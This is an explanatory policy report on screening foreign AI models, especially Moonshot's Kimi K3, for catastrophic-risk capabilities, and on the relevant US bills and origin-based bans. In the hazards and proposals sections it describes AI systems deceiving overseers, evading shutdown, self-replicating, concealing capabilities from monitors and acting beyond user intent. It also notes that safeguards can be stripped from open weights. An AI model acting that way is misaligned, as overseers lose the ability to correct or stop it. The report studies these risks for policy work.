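# Screening foreign AI models for catastrophic-risk capabilities before import or deployment

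## How a foreign AI model enters a country and what screening would check

Screening a foreign AI model means checking, before anyone imports or deploys it, whether it could help cause a catastrophe. The hazards are biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, the disruption of nuclear systems, and models that copy themselves between computers or escape human control. Screening admits or excludes a model based on what it can do, whereas some other rules consider only where its developer is based. People often argue for both kinds of rule at once, but they rest on different evidence and exclude different models. For example, a capability test would admit a harmless Chinese translation model that a rule against Chinese models would exclude, and it would exclude a dangerous Canadian model that the rule would admit.

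Most of the present argument concerns models from China, and much of the difficulty comes from the way those models travel.

### Weights and the release of Kimi K3

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model. The best models from OpenAI and Anthropic are hosted, meaning that the companies keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over a network. An open-weight model is one whose developer posts the weights for anyone to download. In *The ATOM Report*, a statistical survey of open-weight models, Lambert and Brand (2026) consider this term more precise than "open-source", because published weights may carry a restrictive licence and come with little information about how the developer made the model. Most Chinese laboratories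 publish their weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China.

One model can be both hosted and open, and Kimi K3 went from hosted to open in eleven days in July 2026. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced K3 on 16 July. According to the launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights) and was available that day through the company's website, its apps and its API, the interface through which other firms' software sends requests. Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves until then. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6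 Sol and Fable 5* reported that independent testers already placed it close behind the two strongest American models.

On 23 July the British and American government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. Two days later, *Upcoming release* (2026), the page for the model's weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, still showed a countdown. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot posted the full weights there on 27 July, with a technical report and some of its infrastructure software. Lv describes the licence as a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, but the model card lists a "Kimi K3 License".

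### Three routes to the user

Someone who used the Kimi website on 16 July sent text to Moonshot's servers and got text back, but did not receive a copy of the model. Customs officers, who inspect goods, would have had nothing to examine. Nobody imports the model in the ordinary sense; the closest equivalent to an importer is the customer who buys a foreign service.

The provider is best placed to stop this traffic. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences before it could offer its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. The order took the form of an unpublished letter, according to National Law Review, and most of the world lost access to both models. But Anthropic is an American company, and the US government has no such power over a firm in Beijing. It would have to act through domestic parties instead: the app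 stores that carry the Kimi app, internet providers, payment companies, or the customers themselves.

Using a server abroad also means sending data abroad, a concern that is separate from catastrophic risk but affects how models enter a country. Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* reported that when the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove the products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, its stated concerns included servers in China and Chinese authorities' possible access to US data. Many businesses avoid sending data abroad by using a domestic host, a cloud company that downloads the published weights, runs them in its own data centre and sells access. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) describes start-ups that pay services such as Featherless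 and OpenRouter for Chinese models so that user data stays in the United States. Airbnb told Reuters that the few Chinese models it uses run only through approved US-based providers (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026).

When a domestic host runs the model, the weights themselves do cross a border at some point, and the host is best described as the importer because it makes the working copy. Customs still has little to inspect. Moonshot released K3 at four bits per weight, so its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. They would fit on a portable drive, but the host can download them instead. Hugging Face is based in the United States, so an American host may well download the file from an American server, in which case the weights crossed the border when Moonshot uploaded them.

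A government has the most control over the company hosting the model, because the host has an address, staff, customer records and assets it could lose. Few companies can serve a model as large as K3 efficiently, since Moonshot recommends linking 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* says the options under discussion in Washington include security requirements and liability for US companies that host Chinese models.

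In a direct download, the user is importer, host and operator at once. A government could order Hugging Face to take down the model's page, which would stop later downloads from that site but would not affect copies on other platforms, such as China's ModelScope, or copies people already have. It could then only issue orders to individual users, if it could identify them. How much this matters today depends on the model's size. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters make up about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track, and many of those models run on a single ordinary machine. K3 is too large for that, but a Dell page carrying Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists the model as compatible with one of Dell's server lines, so a firm that can afford the hardware can run it on its own premises. A person without a server can rent accelerators from a cloud company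 that may never learn which model they are running.

Copies also change after they arrive. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, and over 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen. Some of these come from developers outside China. National Law Review notes that the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and a version of Singapore's SEA-LION are both built on Qwen. An official who checked only the developer's nationality would admit both as non-Chinese.

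### The hazards

Screening for catastrophic risk concentrates on a few ways a model could contribute to mass harm. It leaves aside most other faults, such as bias, censorship or invented facts.

The biological worry is that a model could guide someone without specialist training through obtaining or producing a dangerous pathogen, or speed up a team that already has the training. Testers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do with the model than without it. Some pathogens spread from person to person, so the harm could extend beyond where it starts.

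Chemical weapons lack that property, and much of the relevant chemistry has been in print for decades. A screener therefore needs to check whether the model supplies the practical help that published sources leave out.

Nuclear risk includes help with building a weapon, where fissile material is scarcer than advice. It also includes nuclear disruption, which means interfering with plants, materials or the command of weapons and has more in common with hacking than with physics.

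Self-replication means a model copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human help. The model would have to buy or steal computing power and survive attempts to remove it. A closed model would first have to get its own weights out of a guarded server, but an open-weight model can skip that step because its weights are already on a public website.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down an AI system. Nobody can test for the situation itself, so testers look for behaviours that could contribute to it, such as a readiness to deceive overseers or work around restrictions. In its launch post, Moonshot lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations and warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. This is a related but very mild behaviour, far from catastrophic, though a screener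 would still want someone other than the developer to measure it.

Hacking contributes to several items on this list but is not listed itself. The July assessment of K3 measured hacking ability.

### Capability and safeguards

A model's capability is what it can do. Its safeguards are the measures meant to stop people from using that capability for harm: training that makes the model refuse certain requests, filters that scan questions and answers, and monitoring of accounts. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was clearly a weaker attacker than the closed American models tested, but that it helped with exploits and network attacks when the testers asked, and its safeguards blocked neither. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails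 frontier US models by a wide margin* explains, but the versions on public sale have them on. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger model whose provider refuses the request.

Safeguards are less reliable once users hold the weights. Filters and account monitoring run on the provider's servers, so they do not come with the model file. Refusal training does, since it is part of the weights, but anyone who can retrain the model can weaken or remove it. A screener can reasonably judge a hosted model with its safeguards in place, provided somebody checks that the provider keeps them on. For an open-weight model, it is sensible to assume that at least some users will remove the safeguards, and to judge what the model can do without them.

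The difference grows over time. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July after Anthropic added safeguards, and every user got the revised version because they all depended on Anthropic's servers. Moonshot can publish a more cautious K3, but that will not change the copies people downloaded on 27 July.

### How widely people use these models

All this matters because a great many people were using foreign open-weight models by 2026. The usage figures in circulation measure different things, and people often quote them without saying what they measure.

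Lambert and Brand used Hugging Face data to track downloads of about 1,500 of the main open language models, and found that Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models 723 million, up from 97 million and 177 million a year earlier. Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads, the largest share of any country. A Stanford analysis, reported by The Decoder, put the Chinese share at 17.1 per cent for the year to August 2025, against 15.8 per cent for American developers. Growth explains some of the difference between the two estimates of the Chinese share. More of it may come from how each analysis treated models from individuals with no clear home country, which account for about half of all downloads over the past four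 years.

Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), an August notice from CCPIT, a Chinese trade body. The notice also includes Alibaba's own figure of more than three billion downloads, which counts other platforms. CCPIT describes that figure as cumulative, while Fortune (2026) reports it as the total for the past six months.

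These download figures count every request for a model file rather than the number of people using the model. Automated software tests inflate the total, while a cloud company that copies a model once and serves it to a million customers may add only one download. The figures are therefore least reliable for domestic hosting, the route over which a government has the most leverage.

Token counts come closer to actual use. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word, and AI companies bill by it. The figures that newspapers quote come from OpenRouter, a marketplace on which developers send requests to competing models, and the denominator changes from one to the next:

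- Among the ten most-used open models each month, Chinese models handled 72.7 per cent of tokens in January 2026, Lambert and Brand found. Closed models are outside this count.
- National Law Review gives roughly 61 per cent of the platform's tokens for mid-2026. The same percentage appears in Aigazine, where it refers to the ten busiest models of one week in February: 5.3 trillion tokens out of 8.7 trillion.
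- Among US companies on OpenRouter, the Chinese share was 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025 and above 30 per cent in every week from 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46 per cent, according to CNBC's figures in Quartz (2026) on 7 July.
- For the same group of companies, eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) passed on a Bloomberg figure of roughly 60 per cent later that month, and Fortune (2026) gave a record 58 per cent by mid-July.
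- For the platform as a whole, Fortune put the Chinese share above 60 per cent in August, out of more than 20 trillion tokens a week.

The jump from a peak of 46 per cent to about 60 within weeks is steep enough to raise some doubt about the exact level. OpenRouter also attracts developers who compare prices, which favours Chinese open models, since its own analyst told CNBC that they cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the leading American ones. A bank that buys directly from OpenAI does not appear in the data. These figures are therefore not shares of the American market, but a rise from under 5 per cent to around half in little more than a year is hard to explain as a measurement error.

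### The steps of a screening system

A government that wanted to screen K3 before its weights became public would have had eleven days from the announcement, and only because Moonshot chose to give notice. Another developer could give none. UK AISI and CAISI published findings on K3's cyber capabilities on the seventh day. A full screening system would need five things, each of which depends on the one before.

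1. Legal power. Some law must allow an official to demand a test and to forbid import, hosting or use. A law about goods at a port would miss all three routes, so the power has to reach services, file transfers or the companies that provide them.
2. Selection. Hugging Face carries more than two million public models, and about half have fewer than 200 downloads. Officials need a rule that picks out the few worth testing, perhaps by size, training effort or performance, and that says when a derivative counts as a new model.
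3. Testing. Evaluators have to bring out the model's full ability in each hazard, and for an open-weight model they have to do it with the safeguards removed. Before release they can get the weights only if the developer hands them over. After release they can simply download them, as can everyone else.
4. Decision. Somebody must say what result is bad enough to refuse a model, and whether it counts in the model's favour that similar help is already available elsewhere. The answer may be a plain yes or no, or admission on conditions that a host can meet and an anonymous downloader can ignore.
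5. Enforcement. The government must get hosts, app stores, model-sharing sites and users to comply, and must be able to recognise the model when it turns up again, altered, under a different name.

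## Proposals to test models for catastrophic risk before release or import

Since December 2024, American politicians have proposed about a dozen plans to test powerful AI models or to let officials stop them. None of the plans, as published or reported by December 2026, creates a separate test for imported models. They deal with powerful models in general and apply to a foreign model only if their definitions cover it.

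The American proposals that single out foreign models exclude them by origin. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) contains Senator Josh Hawley's bill to ban imports of Chinese AI. In November 2026, two House committee chairmen called for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They warned that Chinese models may acquire functions that conventional security evaluations miss, which is a reason not to rely on testing alone.

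### A 90-day review in the Commerce Department

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* is the bill that comes closest to screening foreign models. Mitt Romney introduced it with four colleagues on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

The bill covers models that people in the United States can access and that took more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) to train. A model must also be either general-purpose or designed for work on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or hacking. The bill applies regardless of the developer's nationality, and its definition of "deploy" includes releasing an open-source model. A company in Beijing that trained a large enough model and posted the weights for Americans to download would therefore be deploying it.

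A new office in the Commerce Department would design an evaluation for developers to run themselves. A developer would send the office its results with a written notice. The office could then open a review, and would have 90 days to finish it. Reviewers would score the results against standard rubrics, ask for more material if necessary, and decide whether the developer had done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The baseline for measuring risk would be a person's ability to create such a threat without any frontier model, so a model could fail for giving help that several other frontier models already gave.

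The official in charge could prohibit deployment of a model that failed, and would have to explain why. The developer could ask for a second review, also within 90 days, or appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison, and breaches of the bill's other requirements would carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

The text does not expressly require a developer to wait for the result, although the Commerce Secretary could set timelines by regulation. A prohibition could therefore come too late if the model's weights have already been published.

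A bigger gap in the bill is that the office cannot prohibit a model if a foreign developer never sends a notice, because it can open a review only after receiving a notice and can prohibit a model only after a review. If Moonshot had posted Kimi K3 without sending a notice, the office could have fined the company, and the Attorney General could have asked an American court for an order, but Moonshot is in Beijing and could have ignored both.

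The requirement mostly wouldn't apply to American companies that host foreign models either, because "deploy" covers only what a model's developer does. A cloud company that downloaded K3 and sold access to it unchanged would not be deploying it. If the company fine-tuned K3 (trained it further), it would count as a developer, and the model might then need a national-security evaluation, even if the fine-tuning only taught it to answer customers more politely.

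### Thirty days with the National Security Agency

The 2026 proposals use shorter periods. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, President Trump told agencies to draw up a framework under which developers can choose whether to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licences, preclearance or permits for new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

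Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants to make the review compulsory. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported in September that he had introduced his American AI Security Act, but MeriTalk dates the formal introduction to 10 November, with the Republican Mike Lawler as co-sponsor. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, access to a model before first releasing it and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to complete the review and could extend it once, by another 30 days.

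A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. This protects companies against an agency that never answers, but an understaffed agency would admit models by default.

To launch K3 on 16 July 2026 after a full review, Moonshot would have had to submit the model by 16 June under Gottheimer's basic period, by 17 May with the extension, and by 17 April under the 2024 bill. K3 may not have been finished by then. UK AISI and CAISI were faster, but they assessed only hacking.

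Gottheimer has a separate bill, the China FIREWALL Act, to keep Chinese models off government devices, so he evidently does not expect the NSA's review to settle every concern about them.

### Who should run the tests

Gottheimer argued on 17 November that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. Other lawmakers would give private testers the main role. Under the Frontier Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, a new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The assessors would examine a company's practices and its response to the risks it detects, with requirements that depend on the company's revenue and resources. Much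 of this involves inspecting the company itself, which is hard when the company is abroad and unwilling to cooperate.

Anthropic showed members of Congress a draft bill that also relies on outside evaluators. These evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, regularly review each large developer and its models, and report any imminent risk of the listed kinds within 72 hours (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Only the Commerce Department could then try to block the model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

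The draft sets a high standard for blocking a model. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A capability test can show that a model gives good advice about a pathogen, but to show that more than 50 people are in danger, officials would also need evidence about who is likely to use the advice and how soon. Anthropic has an interest in where the standard is set because the law would apply to it.

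Some senators want the Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, to evaluate models. A bill summary from Senator Blackburn's office describes an evaluation programme there that developers of advanced systems would have to join. The programme would collect data on the likelihood of loss of control and of adversaries turning AI systems into weapons. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal had also proposed an Energy Department programme in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Senator Mark Warner would put NIST, CAISI's parent agency, in charge of testing and verifying models.

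Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring companies to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and obtain federal approval before release. The proposal is part of a broader framework for chartering AI companies, which she has not yet introduced as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

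Who should test models was also the main dispute in Senate talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill under discussion would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. The bill's text was not public by 14 September.

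Who tests a foreign open-weight model matters less than this dispute suggests, because private evaluators and government laboratories depend equally on the developer for access before release. The government's main advantage is that its testers can use classified information, especially about nuclear weapons.

### Approval before deployment and shutdown afterwards

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). After the pause, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems.

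*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, describes an agency that would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage. The agency would also supervise the removal of some of those capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The summary gives no time limit for reviewing a model.

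Other proposals would create powers to intervene when danger appears, regardless of earlier test results. The Frontier Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer plan to include an emergency power to stop dangerous models in their SAFE AI Act, along with compulsory safety frameworks and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced an outline on 19 November, with the bill to follow. Warner's NIST proposal is also called the SAFE AI Act.

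The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, covers only intervention. Large AI companies would have to maintain the means to disable their own models, and the Homeland Security Secretary could order them to do so. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists possible triggers, including an AI system that sabotages a shutdown instruction, conceals its capabilities from monitors, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. Officials could start with a smaller step, such as limiting access or disabling one capability.

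A power like this works on hosted models but not on copies that people have already downloaded.

### The hazards in the proposals

The most detailed list of hazards comes from a proposal that requires no testing at all. Latta (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", or agree to delay a dangerous model after notifying the government. The term covers AI's potential to do any of the following:

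- Substantially help someone develop or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- Disrupt critical infrastructure or take it out of its operators' control, with a significant effect on security, the economy or public health.
- Substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, contain, disable or shut down the AI system, including through deception or evasion.
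- Improve AI capabilities autonomously in a way that creates a reasonable risk of the harms above.
- Threaten national security because a "covered nation", such as China or Russia, or an entity under its control steals, trains, develops or deploys the AI.
- Be vulnerable to theft, tampering or distillation that creates a substantial risk of the harms above or benefits a covered nation.

The list consists mostly of capabilities, but the clause on covered nations adds origin as a criterion. Origin alone would not be enough, because the way the country or company develops or deploys the AI must also pose a significant threat.

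Romney's 2024 bill is much narrower. It forbids officials from requiring the evaluation to cover anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A model that readily deceived its overseers could pass if it had little ability in those areas.

Loss of control is much more prominent in the 2026 proposals, particularly after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that summer. It appears in Latta's definition, the AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft. Gottheimer's bill is an exception, since MeriTalk's description of it mentions only cyber threats and chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

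The proposals treat nuclear risk unevenly. The 2024 bill and Latta's amendment name it, and Cruz mentioned nuclear threats when he described the Senate talks. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI beyond human control as the hazards in Anthropic's draft, but not nuclear or chemical weapons. None of these lists specifically mentions nuclear disruption. Latta's clause on critical infrastructure would presumably cover a power station, but whether it would cover the command of nuclear weapons is less clear.

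Self-replication is also not mentioned by name. The closest match is another trigger in the AI Kill Switch Act, which applies when an AI system gains unauthorised access to its own weights. That trigger is of little use once the weights are public.

### Reach over foreign developers who publish weights

The 2024 bill applies to foreign developers because its definition depends on access by American users. Reports on the later bills mention no equivalent rule. American courts generally presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, so a bill that does not mention foreign developers may not apply to them.

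Some of the thresholds could also miss foreign open-weight developers. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to a company only if it operated the system, offered access over a network and earned at least $500 million a year from it. A laboratory that published its weights and sold no access would fall outside the bill no matter how capable its model was. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft applies to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A developer's revenue is a poor measure of how widely people use its open-weight model, because other companies can host the model and keep the money.

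The Senate talks concerned models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. In July, K3 was slightly behind the leaders in general ability, so a bill limited to the most capable models might miss it, even though its safeguards had failed to stop the attacks that UK AISI and CAISI requested.

Gottheimer's bill has a more basic problem, because Moonshot would have to give an American intelligence agency its unreleased model and details of how it was trained. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company agreeing to that, or the Chinese government allowing it. Sanders and Casar at least acknowledge that an American law alone cannot prevent superintelligence everywhere in the world, since they would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent it.

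Lawmakers could get around part of this by requiring the American host to have a model tested before selling access to it. None of the proposals, as published or reported, clearly does this. The 2024 bill would require cloud companies to check the identity of foreigners who rent American computers, but that rule would not affect an American customer who rented them to run a foreign model.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

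None of the testing bills had become law by the beginning of December 2026. Any still pending when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

Trahan was already reworking the Frontier Act and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The Trump administration had rejected calls for more oversight, and Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto on their own.

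| Proposal and status | Hazards | Tester and time allowed | If the model fails | Foreign developer who publishes weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act: introduced December 2024, lapsed January 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, cyber | Developer tests; Commerce Department has 90 days to review | Ban on deployment | Covered if Americans have access, but no review without the developer's notice |
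| Executive Order 14409: issued June 2026 | Advanced AI security | Government, up to 30 days, voluntary | No compulsory refusal | Can decline, like any developer |
| Latta amendment: offered June 2026 | Weapons, infrastructure, loss of control, self-improvement, covered nations, theft | No required test | No refusal power | No testing duty |
| Frontier Act: introduced mid-2026, under revision | Imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed independent assessors | Emergency suspension or restriction | No special rule reported |
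| AI Kill Switch Act: introduced July 2026 | Loss of control, deaths, economic damage | No test before release | Graduated orders, up to shutdown | Outside the bill if it sells no access |
| Senate talks: no public text by mid-September 2026 | Catastrophic risks, including biological and nuclear threats | In dispute | Block on release, open to court challenge | No special rule reported |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: introduced September 2026 | Superintelligence, resistance to shutdown, cyberattacks | New federal department; no period given | No approval to deploy | Ban on any person or entity; international agreements |
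| American AI Security Act: introduced November 2026 | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological | NSA, 30 days plus one extension of 30 | Developer generally must follow NSA recommendations | No special rule reported |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer): outline November 2026 | Serious and immediate danger | Outside check on developers' work | Emergency power to stop the model | Bill text still to come |
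| Anthropic's draft: not introduced | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Registered outside evaluators, regular reviews | Block by court order | Depends on revenue or research spending |

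## Rules that exclude models by country of origin

While the testing bills were pending in Congress, the US government excluded one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, from its own systems under a 2018 purchasing law. It published no test of what DeepSeek's models could help someone do. Officials can apply rules based on origin without testing models, and American law already contains several such rules.

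### Bans on government purchase and use

A procurement ban bars agencies from buying or running certain products. The main American statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mayer Brown (2025) traces it to a 2017 Department of Homeland Security directive that barred agencies from using products of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Under the act, an interagency council investigates a supplier and can recommend excluding it. The Homeland Security Secretary then issues the order for civilian agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence issues it for intelligence systems. The first public order, in September 2025, concerned the software company Acronis, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

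The DHS order against DeepSeek is dated 24 July 2026, but the department did not publish it until 20 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That could include an American company's software running DeepSeek's weights on American servers. Agencies had 60 days from the order to ask for an exception. Counted from 24 July, that period ended four weeks before the order was published.

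The ban extends to companies that sell to the government. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that civilian contractors with the relevant contract clause must look for DeepSeek products both in what they supply and in what they use to do the work, and report any they find within three business days. A contractor whose programmers use a DeepSeek-based coding assistant on a federal project would have to report it, even if the government never receives the assistant. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private users without federal contracts can still use DeepSeek.

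The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence have each issued an order against DeepSeek. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), neither order gives detailed reasons, and the civilian order is broader because it also covers products built with DeepSeek's technology.

### The ICTS authority and the Kaspersky case

The government would need a different power to keep a model away from private companies. The Commerce Department has one, its authority over "information and communications technology and services" (ICTS). The regulations on eCFR, the government's online code, allow the Commerce Secretary to review the acquisition, import, transfer, installation or use of technology from companies under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia. AGORA's *15 CFR part 7*, a summary of the rules, lists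 artificial intelligence software among the technologies they cover. As written, the rules therefore extend to a Chinese chatbot website, an American company hosting Chinese weights, and a person downloading them.

Commerce first took a case to a final prohibition in 2024, against Kaspersky. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), from the Commerce agency that runs the programme, sets out the steps:

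1. Referral. On 25 August 2021 the Justice Department asked Commerce to review Kaspersky's supply of security software to Americans. Commerce checked that the rules applied: the company was subject to Russian jurisdiction, Americans were party to the transactions, a foreign company owned the intellectual property, and the software was of a listed type.
2. Investigation. Commerce sent Kaspersky a subpoena on 25 May 2022, met the company twice that year, and consulted other agencies about its preliminary findings.
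3. Initial determination. On 5 October 2023 Commerce gave Kaspersky a proposed prohibition with its reasons.
4. Response. A company has 30 days to dispute the findings or propose remedies, under the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Procedures governing response and mitigation*. Kaspersky briefed officials in December and filed its written response on 3 January 2024. It offered to change its American staffing and operations, but Commerce objected that employees in Russia would still have technical access.
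5. Final determination. The Secretary can prohibit the transactions, allow them, or allow them on negotiated conditions. Commerce announced a prohibition on 20 June 2024.

The whole case took two years and ten months. *15 C.F.R. § 791.109*, as it stood in November 2024, gave the Secretary 180 days from accepting a referral but allowed extensions. Even 180 days is far longer than the eleven days Moonshot took to publish Kimi K3's weights after announcing the model. Commerce could avoid a separate case against each developer by writing a rule for a whole class of products, as it has already done for connected vehicles in a separate part of the regulations.

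Commerce officials wrote that the risk from Kaspersky's software depended on whether someone could use it strategically to harm the United States, however good it was at finding viruses. Russian law obliges Kaspersky to help the security services. Its software also had full access to customers' computers, and the company could use updates to install malware or redirect data. Kaspersky pointed to its data policies, but Commerce replied that the company's leaders could change them at will.

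The reasoning about jurisdiction applies equally well to Moonshot. The reasoning about access fits Kimi's website and app, which send users' text to the company, but it fits a copy of K3 in an American data centre much less well, because the host can run it without any connection to Moonshot and Moonshot cannot alter it. For such a copy, Commerce would have to argue that the weights contained something harmful from the beginning.

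Banning sales and updates might not work for language models either. Mayer Brown's *BIS Issues First ICTS Ban Prohibiting Sales and Updates to Kaspersky Products* describes a ban that took effect from 20 July 2024. International Trade Insights reports that Kaspersky announced it would close its American operations. Antivirus software becomes steadily less useful without updates because it needs them to recognise new threats, but a language model keeps working without them.

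The ICTS authority also has a legal limit because it rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not let the president block imports of "informational materials" such as publications and films. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A K3 user could argue that published weights are informational materials too, though that argument would be harder to make for a paid service than for a free file.

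### The Entity List, sanctions and liability for hosts

The Entity List, which often comes up in discussions of banning Chinese models, is an export control. Americans need a licence to send controlled goods, software or technology to a company on the list. Someone who downloads Moonshot's K3 sends the company nothing, so a listing would not by itself make the download illegal. It could still cut the developer off from American technology and frighten its customers. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding the firms to the list, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

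Sanctions go further, since they usually freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. They would clearly cover a paid Kimi subscription, but it is less clear whether they would cover running weights the company gave away months earlier. The United States has recently used sanctions in a dispute over AI, but for a different reason. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over alleged theft of AI trade secrets, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026).

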